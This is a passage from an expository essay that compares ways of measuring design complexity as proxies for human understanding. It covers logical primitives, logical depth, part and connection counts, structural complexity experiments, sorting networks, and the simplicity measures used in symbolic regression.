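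This is reasonable evidence that people learn compressible categories more easily, but weaker evidence about how they read designs. Feldman's participants had seconds to study examples and never saw a formula. Someone reviewing a circuit starts with the formula, may have days to study it, and must work out what follows from it.

### Which primitives do people use?

If people prefer short rules, their mistakes should reveal which language they measure shortness in. Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2016), in *The Logical Primitives of Thought*, used this idea to compare candidate languages. They taught 1,596 people online the meaning of an invented word, "wudsy". Each participant saw sets of one to five coloured shapes, guessed which shapes were wudsy, and then saw the right answers. Most worked through 25 sets. The word had 108 possible meanings across the experiment, from "circle" to "exactly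 one other element is blue". People were right 78% of the time, against 56% for guessing.

The team then built a model of a learner who sees the same examples, prefers shorter rules and gradually forgets. They made versions of this learner with different sets of logical operations. OR, for example, is a single operation in ordinary logic but takes three NANDs, so a learner with only NAND should be slower to guess that "wudsy" means "circle or blue". The team fitted each version to people's answers on one sequence of examples and tested its predictions on another.

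The table shows results for the concepts that need only Boolean logic. The score is a log-likelihood, so values closer to zero are better.

| Operations available to the model | Score | Variation explained in individual answers | Variation explained in average difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND, OR, NOT, "implies", "if and only if" | −16,297 | 88% | 60% |
| AND, OR, NOT | −16,427 | 87% | 70% |
| NAND only | −16,816 | 84% | 61% |
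| As in the top row, but no preference for short rules | −19,122 | 77% | 6% |

The NAND-only language did significantly worse than the richest language, which is evidence that people don't think in the smallest possible set of primitives. The evidence that they use more than AND, OR and NOT is less clear. The richer set scored better than those three alone, but the difference wasn't significant, and the data couldn't distinguish between the four best languages. Piantadosi and colleagues caution that people can represent NAND and might rely on it in other tasks or after suitable priming.

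These results support complexity penalties more than the parity example might suggest. Removing the preference for short rules worsened the predictions far more than switching to NAND did. The NAND model also predicted the average difficulty of concepts about as well as the richest language. On this evidence, a metric in a slightly unnatural language could still help predict which rules people find hard.

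There are two reasons not to rely on this for engineering designs. The Boolean concepts were tiny, mostly with one or two operations, so translating them into another language couldn't lengthen them by much. The model's probabilities for each operation and feature were also fitted to people's answers, which partly compensated for an awkward language. A generator that penalises every gate equally has no such correction. Engineers have specialised vocabularies that online volunteers lack, and a metric could account for them only if somebody measured them.

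### Short descriptions that take a long time to unfold

Even a description in the right language can leave the reader too much to work out. Charles Bennett's *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012) gives the example of a row of cells, each black or white. A cell's next colour is its colour one step ago, switched if exactly two of its four nearest neighbours are black now. This rule fits in a sentence, but from a simple starting pattern it produces a history that grows steadily more intricate.

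Suppose the row has 10,000 cells and a reader wants to know what it looks like after a billion steps. The rule, the starting pattern and the number of steps might take 300 bits to write down. Unless someone finds a shortcut, working out the answer takes ten trillion cell updates. A person who did one per second would need more than 300,000 years. Going from a million steps to a billion adds only about 10 bits to the description but multiplies the work by a thousand.

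Bennett measures this hidden work by logical depth. An object is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that produces it in less than time d is compressible by at least s bits. In the example, a program could skip the computation by storing the final row, but that program would be about 10,000 bits long, roughly 9,700 bits longer than necessary. If every program that produced the row in fewer than ten trillion steps were compressible by at least 9,000 bits, the row would be ten trillion deep with 9,000 bits of significance.

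The definition considers all fast programs because the running time of the shortest program is unstable. A program only a few bits longer might run much faster, in which case the object isn't really deep.

Description length and depth can vary separately. A row of 10,000 white cells has a short description and almost no depth. A row coloured by coin tosses also has almost no depth, because its shortest program just prints it, but its description is long. The row from Bennett's rule could have a short description and enormous depth. A penalty on description length would be lower for this row than for the coin-toss row and similar to the penalty for the white row, although a reader could predict only the white row at a glance.

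Depth is a serious problem for simulatability, but it doesn't always prevent understanding. A short program that sorts a million records makes roughly 20 million comparisons, which nobody could follow by hand, but a programmer still knows that the records will come out in order. Wilkenfeld similarly argues that scientists who depend on computers can understand a theory if they know what kind of result it should predict, but that someone who only knows which button starts the program understands very little.

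Logical depth would also be hard to use as a penalty because, like Kolmogorov complexity, it runs into the problem of programs that never stop. Bennett explains that proving a deep object deep takes exponential effort, and that proving a shallow one shallow is impossible. A designer can count the steps a design takes to run, but that count would be high for the sorting program too.

Getting from a design to its short description can also take work. Bennett calls an object cryptic if finding a near-minimal program from the object itself takes a great deal of computation. An encrypted file, for instance, may have a small minimum description length because a short message and a key are enough to regenerate it, but an outsider who has only the file can't feasibly find them. Someone given parity as 128 unlabelled terms faces a much milder version of this problem, because she has to discover the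 nine-word description herself.

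## Counting parts and connections

Engineers who compare machines usually count components instead of bits. Part count is the number of components in a design. Connection count is the number of pairs of components that touch or pass something between them, such as force, fuel, electricity or a signal. Both take little computation, and a design generator can include either in its complexity penalty. But someone has to decide what counts as one part. A car engine could be one part or several hundred, so these measures also depend on a reference language.

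A comparison of two designs can also depend on what is counted. *Structural Complexity Quantification for Engineered Complex Systems* (Sinha and de Weck, 2013) compares an older jet engine with a newer type that drives its fan through a gearbox.

| Measure | Older engine | Geared engine | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts | 69 | 73 | 6% |
| Connections | 269 | 361 | 34% |
| Parts plus connections | 338 | 434 | 28% |
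| Structural complexity | 548 | 767 | 40% |

The engines have almost the same number of parts, but the new one has a third more connections. The last row shows Sinha and de Weck's own measure, which they designed because two machines with equal numbers of parts and connections can still differ in how their parts are connected.

### Adding the arrangement to the count

Sinha and de Weck define structural complexity as

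C = C1 + C2 × C3

C1 is the total complexity of the individual components, and C2 is the total complexity of the connections. C3, which depends only on the pattern of connections, is the design's graph energy divided by the number of components.

Graph energy is the sum of the eigenvalues, ignoring minus signs, of a design's adjacency matrix. This matrix is a square table with one row and one column for each component, with 1 where two components connect and 0 everywhere else. A number λ is an eigenvalue of the matrix if we can give each component a value (not all of them zero) so that its neighbours' values add up to λ times its own.

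In a star with five parts and four links, one hub connects to each of the other four parts. If the hub has the value 2 and each outer part has the value 1, the hub's neighbours add up to 4, which is twice the hub's value. Each outer part's only neighbour is the hub, whose value is twice the outer part's. So 2 is an eigenvalue. Changing the outer values to −1 shows that −2 is another, and the remaining three are 0. The energy is 2 + 2 = 4.

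In a chain, each part connects to the next. The eigenvalues are √3, 1, 0, −1 and −√3, so the energy is 2√3 + 2, or about 5.46.

The table gives every part and every link a complexity of 1. The formula counts each link twice, once from each end, so C2 is 8.

| Arrangement | Parts | Links | Graph energy | C3 | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 5 | 4 | 4.00 | 0.80 | 11.4 |
| Chain | 5 | 4 | 5.46 | 1.09 | 13.7 |

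Sinha and de Weck interpret high energy as a sign that the structure can't be condensed much. The star's four outer parts have identical rows in the adjacency matrix, so one description covers them all, whereas the chain's rows are all different. C3 is therefore related to description length.

An engineer might still find the chain easier to understand. If its parts are a sensor, a filter, an amplifier, a converter and a display, she can follow the signal one stage at a time, considering at most two neighbours for each. If the star is a controller with four devices, she may have to consider all four to explain what the controller does. The score also does not depend on what the parts are for, so putting the chain's five components in a nonsensical order would leave C at 13.7.

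Another problem is that Sinha and de Weck propose calculating the component scores in C1 from technology readiness, a scale of how close a technology is to proven use. The least mature technology scores 5 and the most mature scores 0. Maturity has some merit as a stand-in because reviewers know old components better, but a microprocessor with decades of service would score 0 however many transistors it contains. For the jet engines, the scores came from engineers who had worked on them.

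### Building molecules from pictures

Sinha, Omer and de Weck (2013), in *Structural Complexity*, tested this measure by asking 12 people to build ten molecules from a ball-and-stick chemistry set, working from pictures. They timed each build, including any time spent correcting mistakes. Every atom had the same complexity score, as did every bond, so the molecules' scores differed only because of the number and arrangement of their pieces. Build time rose roughly as the molecule's score C to the power 1.69, so doubling the score multiplied the time by about 3.2.

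A larger version had 17 people and 12 molecules. *When is complex too complex?* (de Weck, 2016) and Sinha's doctoral thesis (2014) both give an exponent of 1.48 for this version, which means that doubling the score multiplies the time by about 2.8.

If each piece took the same time to pick up and attach, doubling the pieces would only double the time. The time beyond that is presumably spent working out where each piece belongs and fixing errors, so the faster growth is a hint that the experiments measured some thinking as well as handling.

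The experiments provide much weaker evidence for C3. The larger one used molecules of 3 to 46 atoms, and the scores de Weck lists for them correlate at 0.99 with the number of atoms. With molecules like these, anything that grows with C will also grow with a simple part count.

Three of the molecules offer a better test. They have 12 atoms each and the same number of bonds, but their C3 values are 1.00, 1.13 and 1.27, which gives them total scores of 3.40, 3.68 and 4.00. If the exponent of 1.48 applies to them, the last should take about 27% longer to build than the first. If only the counts matter, all three should take the same time. The published exponent comes from all 12 molecules pooled together, so we can't use it to determine which prediction is right.

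*Measuring Complexity at the Requirements Stage* (Vierlboeck, Pugliese et al., 2026) came closer to testing the division by part count in C3. Twenty-three people with technical backgrounds copied ten target assemblies by moving pieces in a three-dimensional virtual space. Graph energy, weighted for the complexity of the pieces and their links, explained 61% of the variation in individual completion times, but only 23% after it was divided by the number of components. Much of the measure's predictive power therefore seems to come from size. The result doesn't test the whole formula, which brings size back in by multiplying C3 by C2.

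When Vierlboeck and colleagues compared tasks instead of individual attempts, the correlation between graph energy and time was 0.95. There were only ten tasks, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.76 to 0.99. They conclude that measures based on eigenvalues capture something that simpler measures of connectivity miss. Density, the share of possible connections that exist, fits that conclusion because it had no significant relationship with time. But a measure that the paper defines as a count of loops did almost exactly as well as graph energy (0.9546 against 0.9545).

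Time in this study also rose linearly with energy. The team attributes the difference from the earlier experiments to how it weighted pieces and links, so the faster-than-linear growth may depend on the set-up.

The study mainly concerns requirements, the written statements of what a system must do. Requirements refer to one another and so form a network, which can have the same shape as a molecule. The participants worked only with molecules, however, and the team accepts that the measures still need testing on real requirements.

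### What assembly time measures

Copying a molecule from a picture is different from understanding a design, because the builder doesn't have to predict what the molecule does, explain any of its parts or notice a mistake in the picture. Someone can wire up a radio kit correctly from the diagram without knowing how a radio works. In the pump example, the accountant could probably have assembled the controller.

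The task does require people to read a structure accurately, and some may do this by grouping its parts. De Weck reports that some participants avoided the steep rise in build time because they could see or infer modules in the model. Someone who recognises a ring of six atoms can build it as one chunk. Sinha and colleagues distinguish complexity, which belongs to the system, from "complicatedness", which also depends on the observer's experience and mental capacity and on how well the design hides its details. *Empirical Validation of Structural Complexity Metric and Complexity Management for Engineering Systems* (Sinha and de Weck, 2016) keeps the same distinction. Complicatedness is much closer to comprehensibility, but the formula for C doesn't measure it.

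Differences in build time between builders also grew with the score, as we would expect when tasks take longer. The standard deviation rose as C to the power 1.3, while the average rose as C to the power 1.48, so the differences shrank slightly as a percentage of the average.

Alkan studied the perception of complexity more directly. Twelve people, mostly postgraduates and researchers at the University of Warwick, built 16 ball-and-stick models and judged how difficult each one was. None had worked in industrial assembly. Build time again rose more than proportionally with the complexity score, and people made more errors and did more rework on the more complex models. The proposed link between the score and perceived complexity is an S-shaped curve, on which people start to find a product complex once its score passes a threshold that varies with their skill and experience.

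The complexity scores in this study came partly from timing the same people as they picked up single atoms and joined pairs of them. A score that includes handling time should predict total build time even if the arrangement poses no mental difficulty. A better test would subtract these handling and joining times from each build time, leaving something closer to the time people spent thinking.

Counts and connection patterns are more convincing as predictors of labour. In *Assembly time modelling through connective complexity metrics*, Mathieson, Wallace and Summers (2012) developed models that predict a product's assembly time before its detailed geometry is available. They trained the models on ten systems and checked them on three.

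Extending the results to engineering work is riskier. De Weck applies an exponent of about 1.5 to research and development, so that a 42% increase in complexity implies a 69% increase in cost. Sinha and colleagues present supporting cost data for families of products such as electric drills and satellites. A power law fits each family almost perfectly (R² = 0.99), but each family has only three products and the curve has two adjustable parameters. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the result isn't statistically significant.

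### Recognising a product from a diagram

In another experiment, engineering students interpreted diagrams instead of building anything. The diagrams were function structures, which show what a product does as boxes (such as "convert electricity to heat") connected by arrows for the flow of materials, energy and signals. For *The Effects of Language and Pruning on Function Structure Interpretability*, Caldwell, Thomas and colleagues drew function structures of a rice cooker, a sander, a workshop vacuum cleaner and an electric screwdriver. Eighteen students on a graduate design course tried to pick out each product from 48 photographs.

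The team varied the size of the diagram and its vocabulary separately. It made the smaller versions with nine pruning rules that remove supporting functions, such as carrying electricity along a wire. Pruning cut the vacuum cleaner diagram from 15 functions to 5. The restricted vocabulary replaced everyday flow labels with standard terms, so "rice" became "solid" and "water" became "liquid".

| Diagram | Average time | Named the exact product | Named it or a similar one |
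|---|---|---|---|
| Full, everyday words | 91.3 s | 64% | 91% |
| Pruned, everyday words | 48.7 s | 72% | 92% |
| Full, restricted words | 144.0 s | 4% | 31% |
| Pruned, restricted words | 111.1 s | 9% | 43% |

Overall, students took 79.9 seconds with pruned diagrams and 117.6 seconds with full ones. They named the exact product 33% of the time with pruned diagrams and 22% with full ones, a difference that just missed significance (p = 0.06). These percentages are lower than the table suggests because the statistical model averages log-odds. Pruning therefore saved time with no sign of lower accuracy.

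Vocabulary had a far larger effect on accuracy. With everyday words, students named the exact product 68% of the time and took 70.0 seconds on average. With the restricted vocabulary, they did so only 6.6% of the time and took 127.6 seconds. They did much better with the full diagrams in everyday words than with the smaller, pruned diagrams in restricted words. A generator that scored only the number of boxes would wrongly rank the pruned diagrams as easier to understand.

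Part of this advantage comes from labels that nearly identify the product. All 18 students recognised the rice cooker from the full diagram in everyday words, and all 18 said that the word "rice" had helped. When they saw the pruned version with "solid" and "liquid", 12 of them chose a coffee maker. Nobody can write a label like "rice" on a machine-generated design until they know what its parts do, so a generator can't get the same benefit simply by printing longer words. The experiment also changed only the names of flows, so it doesn't show whether everyday names for functions would help as much.

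Each student saw all four versions of every product, so earlier diagrams may have helped them recognise later ones. The team gave half the students the diagrams in reverse order and didn't tell anyone that the answers would repeat.

The pruning result needs more careful interpretation when the reader is a safety reviewer. People recognise a product by identifying its purpose, and the pruning rules keep the functions that reveal that purpose but delete others, such as sensing, measuring, stopping and preventing. The rules would remove the level sensor from the pump controller's diagram, even though the building floods if that sensor fails. Caldwell and colleagues recommend pruned diagrams for communicating ideas and suggest putting the missing details in a separate diagram.

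In two earlier studies with 34 students, reported in *Interpretability Analysis of Function Structures* (Thomas, 2010), participants understood the diagrams better when these included the user's actions and the product's surroundings. The pruning rules, however, remove some of the user's actions.

Pruning also changes only the diagram, whereas a penalty on part count changes the product itself. After pruning, the vacuum cleaner still has its wires and switches, and an engineer can look at the full diagram when she needs it.

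### Fewer parts and more coupling

One way to remove a part is to give its job to another part, which engineers call function sharing. In most cars, the steel body holds everything together and also carries current from the lamps back to the battery, which saves a return wire for each lamp. But one corroded contact can then affect several lamps, and current may return through a lamp that should be off. To explain why a brake light dims when the indicator flashes, a mechanic has to know that the two circuits share a path. If every lamp had its own return wire, the car would have more parts, but a bad return connection would affect only one lamp.

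In this example, the part count falls while the number of ways components can affect one another rises. A connection count could reflect this increase, but only if the person drawing the network includes the body's electrical role as well as its mechanical one.

Designers can also merge several parts into one. GE's printed fuel nozzle tip for the LEAP jet engine replaced about 20 separate pieces with one. This removes joints that could leak or fail, and simplifies assembly. But an inspector can no longer take the pieces apart and look at each, and has to scan the part or cut it open to check the internal channels.

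The structural complexity formula can hide this too. Merging the middle three parts of the five-part chain leaves a chain of three. If the merged part gets a complexity of 1 like the others, C falls from 13.7 to 6.8. But the three original parts and the links between them would also score 6.8 on their own. If the merged part gets that complexity instead, C falls only to 12.5.

Sinha and colleagues warn about the same error in system diagrams, where treating a whole subsystem as a single simple component grossly underestimates the total. Their example is the Boeing 787, for which partner companies took on 70% of design and production. They argue that Boeing could see the main modules clearly but not what was inside them, and so struggled to judge how complex the aircraft was becoming.

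De Weck goes further and proposes a "First Law of Systems Engineering". He suggests that, for fixed requirements and performance, designers can move complexity between components and connections but can't reduce the total below some minimum. The law is unproven, but it gives reviewers a reason to ask where the complexity has gone in any design with surprisingly few parts.

### A sorting network with 60 comparators and one with 63

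Part count and description length can also favour different designs. A sorting network is a fixed arrangement of comparators, each of which takes two numbers and puts the smaller on its upper wire and the larger on its lower wire. For 16 inputs, a rule that Ken Batcher published in 1968 gives a network of 63 comparators. Milton Green found one with 60 the following year.

Batcher's rule is to sort each half of the inputs and then merge the two sorted lists. The merge step first merges the numbers in odd positions of both lists, and separately merges those in even positions. It then interleaves the two results and compares the second number with the third, the fourth with the fifth, and so on.

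Merging two single numbers takes 1 comparator. Merging two lists of k numbers takes two merges of half the size plus k − 1 final comparators, so merging two lists of two, four or eight numbers takes 3, 9 or 25 comparators respectively. Sorting eight numbers takes 19 comparators. Sorting 16 takes 19 for each half and 25 to merge the halves, for a total of 63.

A reader can also see why the rule works. A network that sorts every list of zeros and ones sorts every list, by a known theorem. When both halves are in order, the numbers in odd positions contain at most two more zeros than the numbers in even positions. After interleaving, at most one neighbouring pair is out of order, and the final comparators fix it.

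Green's network also starts with a rule. With the wires numbered from 0 to 15 in binary, it takes the four digits in turn and compares every pair of wires whose numbers differ only in that digit. This uses 32 comparators and reduces the 65,536 possible patterns of zeros and ones to 168. The other 28 comparators sort those 168 patterns but don't follow a comparably simple rule. Someone can check all 168 patterns and be certain that the network works without being able to say why those 28 comparators are the right ones.

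A generator that minimises part count will choose Green's network over Batcher's, and so will one that minimises description length when the description is a plain list of comparators. There are 120 possible pairs of wires, so each comparator takes about 7 bits, and the lists come to 420 bits for Green's network and 441 for Batcher's. Batcher's network probably has the shorter description in a language that allows a procedure to call itself. The same few lines of code also produce a network for 1,024 inputs, which has 24,063 comparators.

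Batcher's network is easier to explain than Green's, and it should be easier to inspect. If an experimenter erased one comparator from each drawing, a reader who knows Batcher's rule could find the gap in his network by checking the drawing against the rule. In Green's network, if the missing comparator were one of the last 28, she would have to find an input that comes out in the wrong order and work backwards from there.

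## Formula size and the trade-off with accuracy in symbolic regression

Symbolic regression programs count the parts of a formula much as engineers count comparators. Most of these programs store a formula as a tree, in which each operation branches to its operands and each variable or constant is a leaf. The expression size is the number of nodes in the tree. For example, a√a has four nodes: a multiplication, a square root and two copies of a.

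### How a search produces formulas

PySR is an open-source program for symbolic regression in the sciences. Cranmer (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*, describes how it works. By default, a run starts with 40 populations of 1,000 random formulas, each with three nodes. Within each population, the program repeats three steps:

1. It picks 12 formulas at random and usually selects the best of them.
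2. It copies that formula and changes the copy at random, for example by replacing + with ×, inserting a node or cutting off a branch.
3. It puts the new formula in place of the oldest one in the population.

About 1% of the time, PySR instead swaps branches between two formulas. After a long series of these changes, it simplifies every formula algebraically, adjusts the constants to fit the data, and starts the cycle again.

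PySR simplifies expressions only occasionally because some good formulas are easiest to reach through redundant ones. For example, x·x − x·x equals zero, but changing a single x to y turns it into x·x − x·y. If PySR simplified after every step, it would replace the first expression with 0 and could no longer reach the second with that one change.

Throughout the run, PySR records the most accurate formula it has found at each size. The recorded formulas that are more accurate than every shorter one approximate the Pareto front, which runs from short, inaccurate formulas to long, accurate ones.

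PySR also has an unusual complexity penalty. It multiplies a formula's error by a factor that grows with the number of recent formulas of the same size, rather than adding a fixed amount per node. This spreads the search across all sizes, so PySR doesn't settle too early on one kind of formula. The penalty helps fill in the Pareto front, and the user decides afterwards how much accuracy to give up for a simpler formula.

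### A front for Kepler's planets

Johannes Kepler had figures for six planets, from Mercury to Saturn. Let a be a planet's distance from the Sun, as a multiple of the Earth's, and P its orbital period in years. Suppose a search that can use +, −, ×, ÷ and square roots returns the six formulas below. The errors come from fitting each formula to Kepler's figures.

| Formula for P | Nodes | Mean squared error | On the front? | Score |
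|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 73.7 | Yes | – |
| 2.85a | 3 | 4.44 | Yes | 1.4 |
| a√a | 4 | 0.0028 | Yes | **7.4** |
| 3.19a − 2.24 | 5 | 1.74 | No | – |
| 1.004a√a | 6 | 0.00035 | Yes | 1.0 |
| a(0.21a + 1.11) | 7 | 0.085 | No | – |

The straight line with five nodes and the quadratic with seven are both dominated, because a√a is shorter and more accurate than either.

The last column applies a selection rule that PySR offers for choosing one formula from the front. Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira (2022), in *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression*, define the score as the fall in the logarithm of the error for each unit of added complexity:

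score = (ln previous error − ln error) / (nodes − previous nodes)

"Previous" means the next shorter formula on the front. Going from 2.85a to a√a adds one node and divides the error by about 1,580, for a score of 7.4 (the natural logarithm of 1,580). Adding the constant 1.004 takes two more nodes and divides the error by only 8, for a score of 1.0. The rule selects a√a, which is Kepler's third law.

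The rule is less dependable than this example suggests. A formula's score depends on its neighbour, so if the search had missed 2.85a, the score of a√a would have dropped to 3.4. PySR can also apply the rule to only part of the front. If a user considered only formulas whose error is within 50% of the lowest, the only candidate would be 1.004a√a. Nearly all of the error that this constant removes comes from Saturn, because Kepler's figure for its distance was slightly too low. Bartlett and colleagues object that the score has little justification in information theory, and that almost every program has its own way of balancing accuracy against simplicity.

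### Which of two formulas is simpler?

The programs also measure simplicity differently. In *Complexity Measures for Multi-Objective Symbolic Regression*, Kommenda, Beham and colleagues (2021) compare e^(sin √x) with 7x² + 3x + 5. The first has four nodes and the second has nine, but they argue that the second is intuitively less complex. The table lists several other measures.

| Measure | e^(sin √x) | 7x² + 3x + 5 | Simpler formula |
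|---|---|---|---|
| Node count | 4 | 9 | First |
| SRBench++ simplicity score (higher is simpler) | −1.0 | −1.4 | First |
| Visitation length | 10 | 23 | First |
| Kommenda's recursive measure | 65,536 | 17 | Second |
| Order of nonlinearity, within 0.05 | 2 | 2 | Tie |
| Order of nonlinearity, within 0.01 | 3 | 2 | Second |

In *SRBench++*, a benchmark for symbolic regression programs, de Franca, Virgolin and colleagues define a formula's simplicity score as −log₅(s), rounded to one decimal place, where s is the node count after SymPy has simplified the formula. SymPy stores both √x and x² as powers of x, which takes three nodes instead of two, so its counts are 5 and 10 instead of 4 and 9. Rounding hides some small differences in size. Formulas with 20 to 23 nodes all score −1.9, and those with 24 to 27 all score −2.0.

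Visitation length adds up the sizes of all the subtrees in a formula, including the whole tree and each leaf. For e^(sin √x), this is 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10. The measure penalises nesting, because a deep node belongs to many subtrees. The quadratic has nine nodes and scores 23, while a chain of nine nodes would score 45. The quadratic still ranks as more complex than e^(sin √x), because it has more than twice as many nodes.

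Kommenda's measure depends on which operations a formula uses as well as how it nests them. It works from the leaves upwards:

- A constant scores 1 and a variable scores 2.
- Addition and subtraction add up the scores of their parts.
- Multiplication and division add 1 to the score of each part and multiply the results.
- Squaring something squares its score.
- Sin, cos, tan, exp and log raise 2 to the power of the score inside them.

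In the quadratic, x² scores 4, so 7x² scores (1 + 1) × (4 + 1) = 10. The term 3x scores 6, and the final constant brings the total to 17. Kommenda and colleagues give e^(sin √x) a score of 65,536. This follows if a square root squares the score, so that the steps are 2, 4, 16 and 65,536. But their printed rule cubes the score for a square root, which would give 2²⁵⁶, a number with 78 digits. Either way, the measure reverses the ranking by node count.

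The last measure in the table is Vladislavleva's order of nonlinearity. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (Aldeia, 2025) describes it as the lowest degree of a polynomial that approximates the formula. The quadratic has order 2 by definition. The order of e^(sin √x) depends on the range and on how close the approximation has to be. Between x = 1 and x = 4, a quadratic can stay within about 0.025 of it, so both formulas have order 2 if a gap of 0.05 is acceptable. If the gap can be at most 0.01, a cubic is needed. Between x = 0 and x = 100, the curve turns three times, so the polynomial needs a degree of at least 4.

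When applied to a whole formula, this measure depends only on the formula's values. It would give the same score to cos² x, 1 − sin² x, and any other way of writing that function, however unreadable. It describes how much a curve bends, which may help a reader looking at a graph more than one looking at symbols.

### Nested functions and familiar ones

De Franca and colleagues accept that their simplicity score has a similar problem with nesting. They compare f(g(h(x))), which has four nodes, with f(x) + h(x) × g(x), which has eight, and say that the second can be easier to reason about. A reader can sketch f, g and h separately, then multiply h by g and add f. In the nested formula, the output of h determines which part of g matters, and the output of g determines which part of f matters, so the reader has to work through all three in order to see what happens when x rises.

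If f, g and h are all functions like sin or exp, the nested formula also has the lower visitation length, at 10 compared with 22 for the other formula. But its complexity is much higher under Kommenda's measure, at 65,536 compared with 29.

Kommenda's measure looks like the better guide here, but it can overstate the complexity of a familiar formula. A statistician would recognise the bell curve e^(−0.5x²) immediately, yet it scores 1,024, about 60 times as much as 7x² + 3x + 5, because it nests a square inside an exponential. Cranmer gives a similar example, the dilogarithm, which looks commonplace to a particle physicist and very strange to someone who studies fluids. He argues that the best definition of simplicity is whatever the user finds most interpretable. PySR counts nodes by default, but users can substitute their own measure.

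Aldeia describes another recursive measure, by La Cava and colleagues, which adds up the scores of a node's branches and multiplies the sum by a weight for the operation. The weights are meant to reflect how hard people find each operation, but the person who sets up the program chooses them, and the definition doesn't require evidence from readers.

Kommenda and colleagues compared searches that minimised different measures. They ran each version 50 times on nine problems and examined the most accurate formula on every front. These formulas averaged about 47 nodes when the search minimised node count and about 73 when it minimised the recursive measure. Differences in accuracy were mostly insignificant, although the recursive measure did well on problems with simpler underlying formulas and poorly on the most complicated ones. The study didn't test whether readers find 73 nodes of mostly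 arithmetic easier to follow than 47 nodes with more nesting. Kommenda and colleagues used length to indicate interpretability when they compared the results, even though they had argued that the two are only partly related.

Aldeia's review of the field finds no consensus on any of this. Researchers often use "size", "complexity" and "simplicity" interchangeably while calculating them in different ways. Even a plain node count depends on what happens to the formula first, and recent benchmarks differ on this:

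- SRBench++ simplifies formulas with SymPy before counting.
- Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues (2025), in *Call for Action*, a later update of the original SRBench, make only trivial simplifications, because SymPy is unreliable and can make a formula larger.
- Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SymbolicArena*, have a language model, Opus 5, do the simplifying.

A difference of a few nodes between formulas in two papers may therefore say nothing about the formulas.

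### Charging for operations and constants

A node count is the same for the constant 2 as for 1,788.46, so a search can store extra information in a constant's digits without increasing the count. Bartlett and colleagues avoid this with a two-part code for formulas, which adds the length needed to describe the formula to the length needed to describe its errors.

If a formula has k nodes and uses n different symbols, specifying the symbol at each node takes log₂ n bits, so the structure takes k log₂ n bits. Each constant θ, rounded to the nearest multiple of some step Δ, takes another log₂(|θ|/Δ) + 1 bits, including one for the sign. A finer step takes more bits but lets the formula fit the data better, so the method uses the step that minimises the expected total description length. When the data determine a constant more precisely, more of its digits are worth stating, and the constant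 takes more bits.

The table illustrates this with Kepler's planets. It compares a√a with 1.004a√a, first assuming that the data have errors equivalent to 0.05 years per planet, then assuming 0.02 years. All description lengths are in bits, and the misfit leaves out an amount that is the same for both formulas.

| Assumed error | Formula | Symbols | Constant | Misfit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
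| 0.05 years | a√a | 6.3 | 0 | 4.9 | **11.2** |
| 0.05 years | 1.004a√a | 12.0 | 8.5 | 0.6 | 21.1 |
| 0.02 years | a√a | 6.3 | 0 | 30.5 | 36.8 |
| 0.02 years | 1.004a√a | 12.0 | 9.8 | 3.8 | **25.6** |

If the measurements are rough, the constant adds more to the description length than it saves, but if they are precise, the misfit at Saturn is too large to be an accident and the constant is worth including. This is a sensible way to decide whether the data support an extra constant. But the preferred formula changes with the assumed precision of the measurements, even though an astronomer would find the two formulas about equally easy to read.

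*(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length* (2025) describes the score as essentially the Bayesian evidence, which measures how well a formula predicted the data before anyone tuned its constants, combined with a prior that penalises formulas for using more operators and more kinds of operator. On this reading, a low score is a reason to think a formula is probably right. Bartlett and colleagues claim less, saying that the method looks for the most economical description of the data, which typically generalises best, without assuming that a true formula exists. Neither account mentions whether people can understand the resulting formula.

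### A cosmological law that isn't on the front

Bartlett and colleagues tried the method on the expansion of the universe. They generated every formula with up to ten nodes from a small set of operations, which came to 5.2 million, or 134,234 after they merged duplicates. They then fitted these formulas separately to 32 measurements of the expansion rate and to data on 1,590 supernovae.

The standard answer is the Friedmann equation. In its usual form for the recent universe, the square of the expansion rate equals a constant for dark energy plus a term for matter that grows as (1 + z)³, where z is the redshift, a measure of how much the universe has expanded since the light was emitted. Its description length put it in the top 40 of 5.2 million formulas for both datasets, but dozens of formulas ranked higher. Its rank depended partly on notation. The search wrote the cube as x·x·x, which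 gave the equation nine nodes. Writing it as a power reduced this to seven and moved the equation up slightly.

The winning formula on the first dataset makes the square of the expansion rate proportional to (1 + z)². It is short and easy to read, but also easy to misinterpret. A cosmologist could take it to describe a universe containing only curvature, which would expand in this way. Bartlett and colleagues think that interpretation is wrong and suggest that the exponent of 2 is a compromise between the exponents of 3 for matter and 0 for dark energy.

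Choosing by accuracy alone would have been worse for the reader. The formula that fitted the supernovae best was

(1,788.46 + 1/(1.87 − x))^(1.15^x)

where x is 1 + z. Bartlett and colleagues call it arguably harder to interpret than the formulas their method selected. It also divides by zero at a redshift of 0.87. A complexity penalty does useful work when it rules out formulas like this.

The Friedmann equation wasn't on the Pareto front for either dataset. A more flexible version, with an exponent fitted to the data, ranked 829th for accuracy on the first dataset and 202nd on the second. Bartlett and colleagues conclude that it is important to look at formulas off the front, because the one with the strongest theoretical support may be among them.

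### The choice of operations and units

A search can only return formulas built from the operations it has. Kahlmeyer, Giesen and colleagues, in *Scaling Up Unbiased Search-based Symbolic Regression*, show why this matters with data from a damped pendulum, one whose swings gradually die away. They compare two fits:

- e^(−x) cos(6x)
- a weighted sum of cos(4x), cos(5x), cos(6x), cos(7x) and cos(8x), with weights of 0.06, 0.13, 0.30, 0.23 and 0.08 respectively

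Both formulas predict well outside the training data over the range that Kahlmeyer and colleagues plot, which runs to about x = 3. They point out that only the first has a clear physical interpretation, as an oscillation multiplied by a decay. The second is a sum of cosines, and none of its terms represents damping.

Ranking by size gives the right answer here, since the first formula has 8 nodes and the second has 34. But a program without an exponential function might never find the first one. It could still produce a front of cosine sums, from one term to many, and a user could pick the one with the best trade-off. The user could not tell from that front that a much clearer formula exists in another language.

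Interpreting the formula physically also helps a reader predict where it will fail. All five cosines repeat every 2π, and their sum is symmetric about x = π (about 3.14). Beyond that point, the sum retraces its earlier values in reverse, so the pendulum would start swinging more widely again without a push. By x = 2π the sum would be back at 0.80, whereas the damped formula gives 0.002. A reader who knows how cosines behave could predict this failure from the formula, but a test that stopped at x = 3 would miss it.

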